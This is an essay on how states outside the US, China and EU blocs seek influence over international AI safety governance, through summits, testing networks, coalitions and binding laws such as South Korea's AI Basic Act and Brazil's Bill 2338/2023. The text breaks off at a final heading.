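# How states outside the major AI blocs try to shape international AI safety governance

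## Which states are meant, and where they can act

International AI safety governance is the mix of treaties, voluntary codes, summits and testing bodies through which governments try to limit the harm that the most capable AI systems could do. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of those systems, and the European Union has the most developed law on them. Other countries have to accept models that foreign companies design, train and sell. Since 2023, many of their governments have still tried to influence how AI safety is governed internationally. Britain called the first global summit on AI safety, Japan led the G7 group of rich democracies in agreeing a code of conduct for AI developers, and Singapore and Kenya joined a network of government testing bodies.

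A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. An AI safety institute is a state body that runs evaluations and researches the risks of AI. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute.

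### Blocs, non-bloc states and middle powers

The three major blocs are the United States, China and the EU, which have the most influence over AI governance. A non-bloc state is any country other than the United States, China and the EU's member states. This excludes Germany and France, which are bound by EU law and help write it. Canada and Norway count as non-bloc states, although both are military allies of the United States.

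The EU is unusual among the blocs because it ranks as one for its market and its AI Act, the 2024 law that puts duties directly on the companies that make general-purpose models, rather than for the number of models it produces. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts one notable model from the whole Union in 2025, the same number as from Canada.

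Most of the literature instead uses the term "middle powers", and uses it loosely. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, popularised the term in a speech at Davos in January 2026. In September, GZERO Media, an outlet that covers international politics, observed that nobody had yet clearly defined it. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Anton Leicht defines middle powers as advanced economies with some niche or source of leverage in a world that the two AI powers dominate. He suggests the G20 minus the United States and China as a shorthand. Taken literally, that excludes Switzerland, Norway, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

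*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) defines a middle power by position rather than wealth, as any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough of a market, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models. Schwab and colleagues point out that a wealth test would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the stricter duties for AI providers. Every jurisdiction in the group must govern models from companies that it can neither license nor tax.

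The cut-off for "hosts no frontier developer" comes from a Californian statute, Senate Bill 53, which calls a model "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to published estimates, no company with its headquarters in the twenty jurisdictions had trained such a model by 30 July 2026. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada came close enough to need discussion. (Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but its parent company is American.) One large training run could change a jurisdiction's status.

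Their twenty jurisdictions include the EU itself, France and Germany, which leaves seventeen outside the bloc. Norway is not among them. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, also counts the EU as a middle power, and its *Capability club*, from February 2026, has the EU leading the others. So if someone claims that middle powers have changed how AI companies behave, the first thing to check is whether the example is the EU's AI Act. If it is, the claim may be true but offer very little evidence about the prospects of Singapore or Canada.

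### How concentrated the capacity is

ECFR estimates that the United States and China have around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and counts 73 cutting-edge models from the two countries in 2024 against 13 from everywhere else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that as of May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China held 15%, also around 90% in total.

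Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a newer estimate, from October 2026 and based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That would leave about 18% for all other countries, compared with 10% in the older estimate. The difference doesn't show that these countries are catching up, because the older estimate adds up the clusters Epoch knows about, while the newer one tracks chip shipments.

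Both estimates also describe where the machines are, not who owns them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% at the start of 2024. All five are American and run data centres abroad, so the share that other governments could direct in a dispute is probably well below 18%.

For 2025, the latest full year, Stanford HAI attributes 50 notable models to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and 1 each to Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the year's 95. Epoch AI's staff compile the list by hand, and they can include a model for historical interest or a high citation count as well as for being state of the art. A paper with authors in two countries counts for both. South Korea's five models indicate a real industry, but they don't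 make the country home to a frontier developer on the test that Schwab and colleagues use. The difference between these figures and ECFR's 2024 count isn't a reliable measure of change, since Stanford HAI warns that even its own yearly totals shift as Epoch adds older models.

The rest of the world is short of computing power and frontier companies, but it has other assets. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, according to Stanford HAI. Much of the argument about what non-bloc states can achieve is over whether they can use such assets to gain influence over frontier models.

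### Allies and neutrals

Some non-bloc states have a defence treaty with the United States. Britain, Canada and Norway have one through NATO, while Japan, South Korea and Australia have separate security treaties. Switzerland, Singapore, India and Kenya have none.

"Neutral" describes those last four states only loosely. Swiss neutrality is a legal status that the European powers recognised in 1815, while Singapore and India avoid taking sides as a policy, which a government could drop. Leicht describes India as balancing, trying to keep relations with China somewhat amicable while tying its economy closely to the United States and the big American technology companies. Kenya is closer to the United States than the label suggests. The United States named it a "major non-NATO ally" in 2024, which brings military cooperation but no promise of defence.

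The United Arab Emirates is a mixed case. It has no mutual defence treaty with the United States and does a lot of business with China, but its largest AI project is a joint one with American companies. Epoch AI's data on computing clusters list a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and then operate with several American partners. The UAE can still call itself unaligned, but it has much to lose from a dispute with Washington because its AI industry depends on American hardware.

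The division could decide who gets the best chips and models. Leicht expects that if the great powers restrict access to their best models, trusted partners will get them first, much as members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance receive sensitive technology now. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a chip export rule along roughly these lines, which would have let eighteen jurisdictions import advanced AI chips more or less freely. The Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply. All six allies named above were on the list, while Switzerland, Singapore, India, Kenya and the Emirates were not. The list did not match treaty membership exactly (Poland, a NATO member, was left off and neutral Ireland was included), but a Swiss official could reasonably have concluded that neutrality might restrict Switzerland's access to chips.

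The benefits of neutrality are less clear. A US ally can hope for earlier access to models and a hearing in Washington, but Beijing has less reason to accept it as a host or referee. A neutral state may have less access and influence but be more acceptable to Beijing in those roles, if neutrality matters at all in a contest over chips and software.

### The forums

Five forums matter most, and in four of them nothing that the participants agree is binding. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and moved on to South Korea, France and, in February 2026, India. The host decides whom to invite and largely sets the agenda, and the meetings end in declarations and pledges. Safety institutes and similar bodies meet in what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the EU founded it in 2024, including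 Kenya, Singapore and the United States but not China. The network compares testing methods and can't require anyone to submit to a test. The Hiroshima Process began under Japan's G7 presidency in 2023 and produced principles and a code of conduct that developers follow voluntarily. According to Schwab and colleagues, it was the first multilateral instrument to single out the most advanced systems by capability. States outside the G7 can join as "Friends", a status held by sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues sampled.

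The exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its members drafted the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States (TRT World, *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Countries outside Europe may join, but no state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in the negotiations. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it addresses frontier safety only marginally. Each party has some choice in how to deal with private companies, and Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them in full.

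Two years after it opened for signature, the convention is still not in force. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member of the Council and so doesn't count towards the three. Signatories do have a small legal duty, under the general law of treaties, not to act to defeat the treaty's purpose. Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland have signed. Australia, South Korea, Singapore, India, Kenya and the Emirates have not. That means four of the six allies have signed, compared with one of the other five states, but Britain, Norway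 and Switzerland all belong to the Council of Europe, which may explain their signatures better than any alliance does.

The newest and widest forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created by resolution and which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All UN members may attend, as may accredited companies, universities and campaign groups, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Delegations came from 163 countries, by the count in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue is meant to exchange practice and build common approaches, and it produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who reported "emerging convergence" in four areas. The first two, as listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*,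 are AI's promise for development and the divide between countries in computing power, data and skills. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* treats the choice of two small states as an attempt to shift influence away from the Western governments that usually run such meetings. That may well have been the intention, but the chairs gain much more visibility than power because the forum makes no decisions.

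### Five approaches, and two kinds of success

Non-bloc states have tried, or been urged by their advisers to try, five approaches, and most governments mix them. A state can write binding rules, which carry legal consequences if broken, and hope that companies will find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. It can bring governments, companies and scientists together and draft the agenda and the text they discuss. It can supply technical expertise, so that developers and other governments come to rely on its evaluations. It can join with other states to gain leverage, which is the ability to penalize a developer or another state, or to withhold a benefit. ECFR's proposed club is a version of this, though it would begin with shared AI development and leave regulation for later, because most of the likely members care more about innovation. The fifth approach, whose best-known advocate is Leicht,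 is to put national interests first by securing access to good models, governing how people use them at home, and no longer trying to constrain frontier developers from a distance.

Success here can mean standing, where more powerful parties accept that a state may host their talks, draft their texts or check their claims, or influence, where those parties change what they do. A state can have standing without influence. France is a bloc member, but its experience in September 2026 illustrates the point for other states too. It convened a UN Security Council meeting on the risks of AI, where leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face warned of a threat to humanity, but this did not change US or Chinese policy. As GZERO Media reported, neither country was willing to slow down, and President Trump used his own speech at the UN that week to reject any global scheme to control the technology.

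A government can also have influence without standing. One that controls a scarce part of the chip supply chain could change developers' plans even if nobody accepts it as a mediator. Standing is easier to document, because guest lists, communiqués and access agreements are mostly public. Showing influence means establishing that a developer or a great power did something it would not have done anyway. A safety measure announced at a summit may not meet that test, because companies have good reason to announce measures there that they were already planning.

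## Why states without frontier developers seek a lead in AI safety

Judging by what they say and do about AI safety, governments outside the blocs seem to have five motives. They worry about harm from models that foreign companies control. They fear that a great power will cut off their access to the best models, or coerce them by threatening to. An uncontrolled race between the United States and China would affect them too, so they want the two countries to talk. They want prestige, and the investment that may follow it. Their voters also ask for protection. Most governments have several of these motives, but different motives lead to different policies. For example, a government that only wants prestige has little reason to keep paying for safety tests after hosting a summit.

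### Exposure, and demand for protection at home

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged one user's ChatGPT conversations several times, and the company banned the account. In February 2026, the same person carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. OpenAI did not tell the police about the user until after the killings, The Canadian Press (2026) reported. When Canadian officials met the company two weeks later, they expressed "disappointment", and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that all options for regulating chatbots were under consideration.

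Canada was exposed in this case because a foreign company decided whether to warn Canadian police about a threat in Canada, and the Canadian government had no part in the decision. The country is also exposed to harms that haven't happened yet. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who oversees the International AI Safety Report, told a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 that countries like Canada have a lot to lose if others use advanced AI unsafely, maliciously or "simply to dominate us economically" (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published that month, the government promises to work with frontier companies to protect critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems".

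Public demand overlaps with exposure, but it tends to follow visible harms. Canadians are wary of AI in general. Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, according to surveys cited in the government's strategy. In a poll of 1,687 Canadians reported by meadowlakeNOW, a local news site, 60% said that legislation for safe and ethical AI should be the minister's top priority or a very high one, while only 24% said the same of removing regulation so that Canadian companies could compete with American ones.

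Canada's government has an economic reason to take safety concerns seriously. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the target is 60% by 2034. In its AI strategy, the government argues that people won't adopt a technology they consider dangerous, so "trust is not a brake on innovation". That argument gives ministers a reason to fund protections, but it favours those that customers notice. A label for trustworthy products may increase adoption more than a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because few customers would hear about the test.

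### Access and coercion

Carney's speech at Davos in January 2026 is the best-known statement of the second fear. In the transcript, published as the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026), he argues that great powers use economic integration to coerce other countries, through tariffs, financial infrastructure and supply chains. Middle powers that negotiate alone with a hegemon "negotiate from weakness", he says, and end up competing to be the most accommodating. He wants them to act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". His only sentence on AI said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies.

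Carney said in the speech that countries earn the right to take principled stands by reducing their vulnerability to retaliation. This point matters more for AI safety than his famous line about the menu. If he is right, a country that depends on American models can't credibly threaten their makers with strict rules until it has found other suppliers.

Carney applied the argument to AI on 4 June, when he launched the strategy and warned that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). Eight days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US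 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer but kept its other models available. It believed the government was reacting to a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, did not think this justified the order, and said it was working to restore access.

Two days later, Carney said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they didn't learn from what had happened and diversify.

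The episode is good evidence that the fear is reasonable, but it gives much less support to leading on safety as the remedy. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, as Anthropic noted in the same statement, yet the order made no exception for British users. A second supplier or a model of its own is what protects a country against a cut-off. Safety expertise helps in a narrower way. Washington gave national security as its reason, and a government with its own evaluators can better judge whether such a reason is sound.

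Carney doesn't seem to think Canada should keep its distance from Washington either. According to BetaKit, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI risks at the G7 summit that week, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

### Talks between rivals, and the appeal of hosting

Singapore is the clearest case of a state with an interest in getting the Americans and the Chinese to meet. It has good relations with both and is very unlikely to train a frontier model, so if a race between them causes an accident, Singapore will suffer from decisions it had no say in. In April 2025 its government hosted a meeting of AI safety researchers that included people from the United States and China and from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and one of the organisers, explained why rivals would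 come. He said companies can share their safety concerns without sharing their "secret sauce", and governments don't want disasters in each other's countries (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). He also told the news agency AFP that the "Americans and the Chinese agree" about which research needs doing (The Star, 2025, *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*).

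Those are an organiser's words, but the hosts describe their aim more blandly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) aims to identify areas of safety research that are broadly agreed to be valuable, and through them to build a "trusted ecosystem for AI use". A government that wants to host both sides has good reason not to say publicly that it is worried about them, so the bland wording is weak evidence either way.

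Singapore also wants its region to have a say in AI safety. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a testing challenge that Singapore organised to see how advanced models handle the languages and values of Southeast Asia. Experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam took part, and China, India, Japan and South Korea were also involved. Exposure is a motive here too, because American developers may well miss regional problems when they test mainly in English.

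The Swiss government openly states its interest in prestige. In *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the Federal Council, the country's executive, said it wanted to host the summit in Geneva to help shape the debate on AI and its international governance, to highlight international law and fundamental rights, and to reinforce Switzerland's position as "a strong and dynamic research and innovation hub".

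Other Swiss bodies have used the summit to promote the country to business. *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), from the official investment promotion agency Switzerland Global Enterprise, reports the plan and then invites readers to download its "Handbook for Investors". *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* (2026), from the business association digitalswitzerland, calls the event a chance to present the country as "a premier location for trustworthy AI". When President Guy Parmelin announced the summit in New Delhi, he called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" (Swissinfo, 2026). None of this makes the concern for governance insincere. Geneva's economy depends partly on international organisations, so Switzerland's interest in good governance is unusually hard to separate from its commercial interests.

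### Four routes to sovereign AI

Many of these governments now describe such aims as "sovereign AI", which Chatham House, a London think tank, defines as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) concludes that almost no country can be completely independent and sets out four partial substitutes: specialize, align, share or hedge.

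A country that specializes tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan has TSMC. Chatham House advises governments to look for existing strengths, concentrate on one or two of them and block foreign takeovers. It regards Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain. But nobody knows which niche will matter in the 2030s, and a country that finds one must still decide what to ask for in return. Chatham House suggests guaranteed long-term access to advanced models, which is close to Leicht's advice to put access first. A government could ask for safety conditions instead, but it probably won't have enough leverage to get both.

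Aligning means committing to one superpower in exchange for access, security and lower costs. The UAE did this with the United States, and Chatham House thinks it bargained well because it had capital and energy to offer. An aligned country may have to adopt its patron's standards and regulations even where it would prefer others, which leaves less room for a safety policy of its own. It also relies on the patron staying willing to supply it. The Fable order, which came four months after Chatham House published its paper, covered all foreigners, including those from aligned countries. Chatham House advises aligned countries to keep enough technical staff at home to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, and this part of its advice overlaps with safety work.

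Some countries pursue AI sovereignty together by pooling their money, computing power and purchasing. The EU has gone furthest, though its members still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours partnerships built on complementary strengths over an independence that middle powers can't attain. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, with plans for common models, infrastructure and evaluation standards. Here the wish for sovereignty supports safety fairly directly, since partners who buy the same models have a reason to agree on how to test them. This approach depends on members trusting one another and keeping their agreements.

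Japan and Singapore hedge. Japan buys chips and cloud services from American companies and invests in Japanese-language models for its own government. A hedging country needs staff who can combine systems from several suppliers, and it risks making all of those suppliers suspicious. Chatham House points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make hedging easier. The conflict between sovereignty and safety is also clearest with these models. Nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on a country's own machines, but its developer also can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The Government of Canada wants to lead an international effort to fund open-source AI and argues that openness helps outside evaluators. It does, but developers still can't monitor or withdraw models that run on other people's machines.

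### What budgets and laws show

Different motives should lead to different policies. A government worried about exposure to AI risks should pay for testing and require companies to report serious incidents, even when this brings no publicity. One that fears losing access to AI should spend on computing power, domestic companies and alternative suppliers. A government that wants the great powers to talk should pay for meetings that both will attend, including dull technical ones. One that seeks prestige should host meetings rather than pass laws. Public demand should lead to laws about visible harms, such as chatbots that endanger children.

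Canada's AI strategy contains C$2.3 billion in spending (Swensrude, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, 2026). The AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million, or about 2%, the same amount as a programme to help artists and other creators use AI. Affordable computing power for smaller companies gets C$700 million, and a fund for promising technology companies gets C$500 million. The totals include measures announced earlier (Global Government Forum, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, 2026). Testing a model also costs far less than building data centres, so a small share of the budget doesn't prove that ministers consider safety unimportant. But the proportions fit a government that mainly fears dependence.

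Canadian law is more consistent with public demand than with exposure as the motive. The government plans no AI-specific regulation and will rely on privacy and online safety legislation, according to law professor Michael Geist. Solomon has said that the previous government "over-indexed" on regulation. CUPE, Canada's largest union, accused the government of playing down protections, The Logic reported. By 12 June, ministers were moving to regulate chatbots after all. *Canada’s move to regulate AI chatbots after Tumbler Ridge shooting raises doubts* (Cheng, 2026) reported concerns about loopholes.

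The strategy mentions the value of incident reporting, but its list of actions on safe AI doesn't include a duty on developers to report incidents. The omission is striking four months after Tumbler Ridge, where the complaint was that a company had not shared a warning. The safety institute did respond to the case, and by April it was looking at OpenAI's protocols (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). So exposure has had some effect in Canada, though less than ministers' language suggests.

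Switzerland looks more like a state seeking prestige. In 2025 the Swiss Federal Council assumed that the existing budget and sponsors would cover the 2027 Geneva AI summit, at no extra cost to the federal government. By August 2026, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), it put the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million and said that sponsors would have no influence over the agenda. The summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the safe and responsible use of AI. Switzerland was not a founder of the international network of testing bodies. It has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which a summit host doesn't need to do, but hasn't ratified it.

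Singapore best fits the other two motives. It helped found the testing network, organised its own tests, and chose to host a meeting of researchers, which attracts much less attention than a summit of presidents. However, its regional tests were about language and values, so they are little evidence of how much it would spend to guard against catastrophe. Singapore may also have wanted prestige, since the document that came out of the meeting bears its name.

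### Is safety leadership a cheap substitute for industry?

A sceptic could explain most of this without assuming much concern for safety. A country that can't build frontier models would still like influence over AI, and hosting a conference or funding a small institute is the cheapest way to get it. The Swiss summit, for example, costs CHF 6 million, with sponsors helping. On this view, governments choose safety because other ways of gaining influence are too expensive, not because they have something to contribute. Aspen Digital's summary of meetings on American and British competitiveness describes Britain as far behind the United States and China in AI development but very good at certain other things, such as convening.

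A sceptic can add that the importance is mostly for show. An adviser told the Ottawa meeting that "if Mark Carney got up right now and said that we want to pause" AI development, "nothing would happen". BetaKit quoted the adviser anonymously, under the meeting's rules. The adviser drew a different conclusion from the sceptic's, that middle powers need a coalition to gain the bargaining power they lack. But the remark also implies that Canada can't yet do much by itself.

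Chatham House argues that leadership in regulation and governance can raise a country's status, and that countries exercise power by shaping standards and managing dependence as well as by having the best technology. That is a good answer to the charge that safety work is pointless, but the sceptic's complaint is about influence, which is not the same as status. I am more convinced by the other reply, that low cost is no argument against a policy.

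Evaluating a model costs a small fraction of what training one does, so it makes sense for a country with good scientists and little capital to fund evaluators. Anthropic let British evaluators test Fable's safeguards before its release, and Britain did not need a frontier developer of its own to get that access.

Some people inside the companies may also want such work. Another participant in Ottawa, back from a trip to California, said that a number of people working on frontier models wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate" because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. This account is second-hand and anonymous, and these employees don't necessarily speak for their employers.

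If states seek a lead in AI safety as a substitute for an AI industry, as sceptics argue, they should lose interest in it as they acquire an industry to protect. The evidence from Canada, which has the AI developer Cohere, is mixed. Its government has dropped its predecessor's plans for an AI law while spending heavily on domestic companies, as sceptics would expect, but it has also given its safety institute more money.

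## The case for writing binding rules

Canada's government dropped its predecessor's plans for an AI law, and the Tumbler Ridge killings are a good argument for having one. OpenAI was free to decide whether to warn the police, so Canadian officials could not point afterwards to a rule it had broken. If a statute had required developers to report credible threats of violence, OpenAI would have had to apply the statute's test and answer to a Canadian regulator for its decision.

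### What a law adds to a pledge

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment whenever keeping it would hurt the business. This tends to happen when the commitment matters most, such as when a rival is about to release a better model. A new owner or chief executive may feel no obligation to keep an old promise, and some companies never make the promise at all. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code on AI carries little weight because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

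A law covers companies that would never have signed a voluntary commitment. It still applies after a company changes hands, and it stays in force until the legislature repeals it. A law can also help more careful developers, because a company that spends three months on safety tests falls behind one that skips them unless the law requires both to run them.

For a state without frontier developers, the most important part of the argument is that governments control what companies may sell on their territory, wherever those companies build their models. Governments already use this power over foreign cars and medicines, and a country can require seat belts without having a car industry. A model from California reaches users in Seoul through subscriptions, cloud contracts and apps, all of which the South Korean government can regulate.

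The EU AI Act shows what such a law can contain. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it adversarially and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office can demand information, evaluate the model itself, and restrict it or have it withdrawn. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. No other jurisdiction has all of these provisions in force, though South Korea comes closest.

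### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes three parts: transparency duties for generative AI, safety duties for the most powerful models, and broader duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields. An operator of a high-impact system must have a plan to protect users, a way for humans to intervene, and records of its safety measures. If a system is both powerful and high-impact, both sets of duties apply, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

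The part of South Korea's law that matters most for frontier safety covers "high-performance" AI, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, ten times the EU's. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life cycle among the possible duties. Schwab and colleagues read the decree that implements the law as also requiring that the model be state of the art and that its risks be severe before these duties apply. In the EU, passing the lower threshold is enough to create a presumption that a model falls under the strictest duties, which the provider may try to rebut. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face those duties in the EU, unless its provider rebutted the presumption, but none of South Korea's duties for high-performance AI.

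No South Korean company had trained a model that large by July 2026, so for now the Act's heaviest duties can apply only to foreign developers. South Korea is therefore a test of whether a state can bind companies that build their models elsewhere.

South Korea requires large foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google to appoint a local representative, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, which gives the ministry someone in the country to receive its orders. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. It applies to failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying a ministerial order to stop or correct something. According to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*,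 orders come first, and a company is fined only if it persists.

Even these fines are mostly on hold. Companies had asked the government to suspend the underlying duties. The ministry refused but promised flexible enforcement, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The US government's International Trade Administration reports that the ministry will generally neither investigate nor fine anyone during a grace period of at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. Officials may extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Frontier developers therefore have legal duties in South Korea, but the ministry will rarely enforce them until at least January 2027.

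The Act also has gaps that enforcement wouldn't fill. Neither the Act nor the decree requires anyone to report serious AI incidents, though the ministry was consulting on a draft notice for high-performance AI that may partly correct this. The Act's risk-assessment duties refer to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but not to biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. The Act also exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

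Some technology policy critics think the Act already goes too far. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, praises the Act's industrial policy but calls its compute threshold blunt and objects that companies must report on their procedures when regulators should look at how systems perform. The objection about procedure is fair, because a company can write an excellent risk management plan for a dangerous model. But to regulate performance, a government has to say what counts as passing, and Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of testing provisions, in all the jurisdictions they studied, name a test without giving a threshold or a failure condition. Until someone can supply those, legislatures may only be able to write rules about procedure.

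### Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 has advanced further than the other stricter proposals, but it has stalled in the lower house. A Senate committee approved a revised text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed it unanimously five days later. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), written for a civil society group, analyses the text the committee approved. In the lower house, the bill's rapporteur was due to publish his opinion on 19 May 2026, with a vote on 27 May, but neither happened. By 21 August there was still no date for a vote, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

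Further delays are likely. In Brazil only the executive may propose new administrative bodies, so the government had to submit a companion bill in December 2025 to create the system of regulators, and the lower house must combine it with the AI bill. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* points out that if the house makes significant changes, the bill must go back to the Senate. Brazil also holds elections in 2026.

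The bill would apply to companies that develop or deploy AI, with fines of up to R$50 million or 2% of annual revenue, according to FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*, a summary from a compliance software vendor. Providers would have to report incidents by a deadline that sectoral authorities would set. The most controversial clause, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, would make developers pay for the copyrighted works they use to train commercial systems. The industry warns that developers would train their models outside Brazil instead, as The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports. Artists and cultural organizations reply that unless payment is enforceable, AI companies will profit from their work without paying them.

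Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of February 2026 would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and require providers to assess risks before release. Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill of November 2025 would also provide for accredited auditors and require a minister to report on compliance each year. Both bills were still in committee at the end of July 2026. Chile has a similar bill from 2024, but two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected it to go no further in its present form. Academics, companies and campaigners opposed the text at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

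Schwab and colleagues describe these four bills as the only texts outside the EU that would bind providers to all three of evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting. That description seems to fit only Brazil's bill. By the study's own coding, the Nigerian and Chilean bills contain no duty to report incidents, and Kenya's only provision on reporting is a commitment in its national strategy.

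### Japan and Canada

Japan has taken the opposite course. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act provides for no fines. Schwab and colleagues count five Japanese instruments that deal with general-purpose AI and classify none of them as binding law.

Companies in Japan still face pressure from the government. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds, which named no company, though everyone knew which one it referred to. The government also uses its purchasing power. Its 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to complete check sheets, with one verification before release and another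 after any major update to the model. Only companies that sell to the government have to comply, but most frontier developers would like to sell to it.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the previous government introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. The present government plans no replacement. The failure is a warning to supporters of binding rules that a bill, like a pledge, can fail, even after years of work. They tend to leave out this risk when they compare the permanence of a law with the fragility of a pledge.

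### Comply, tailor or leave

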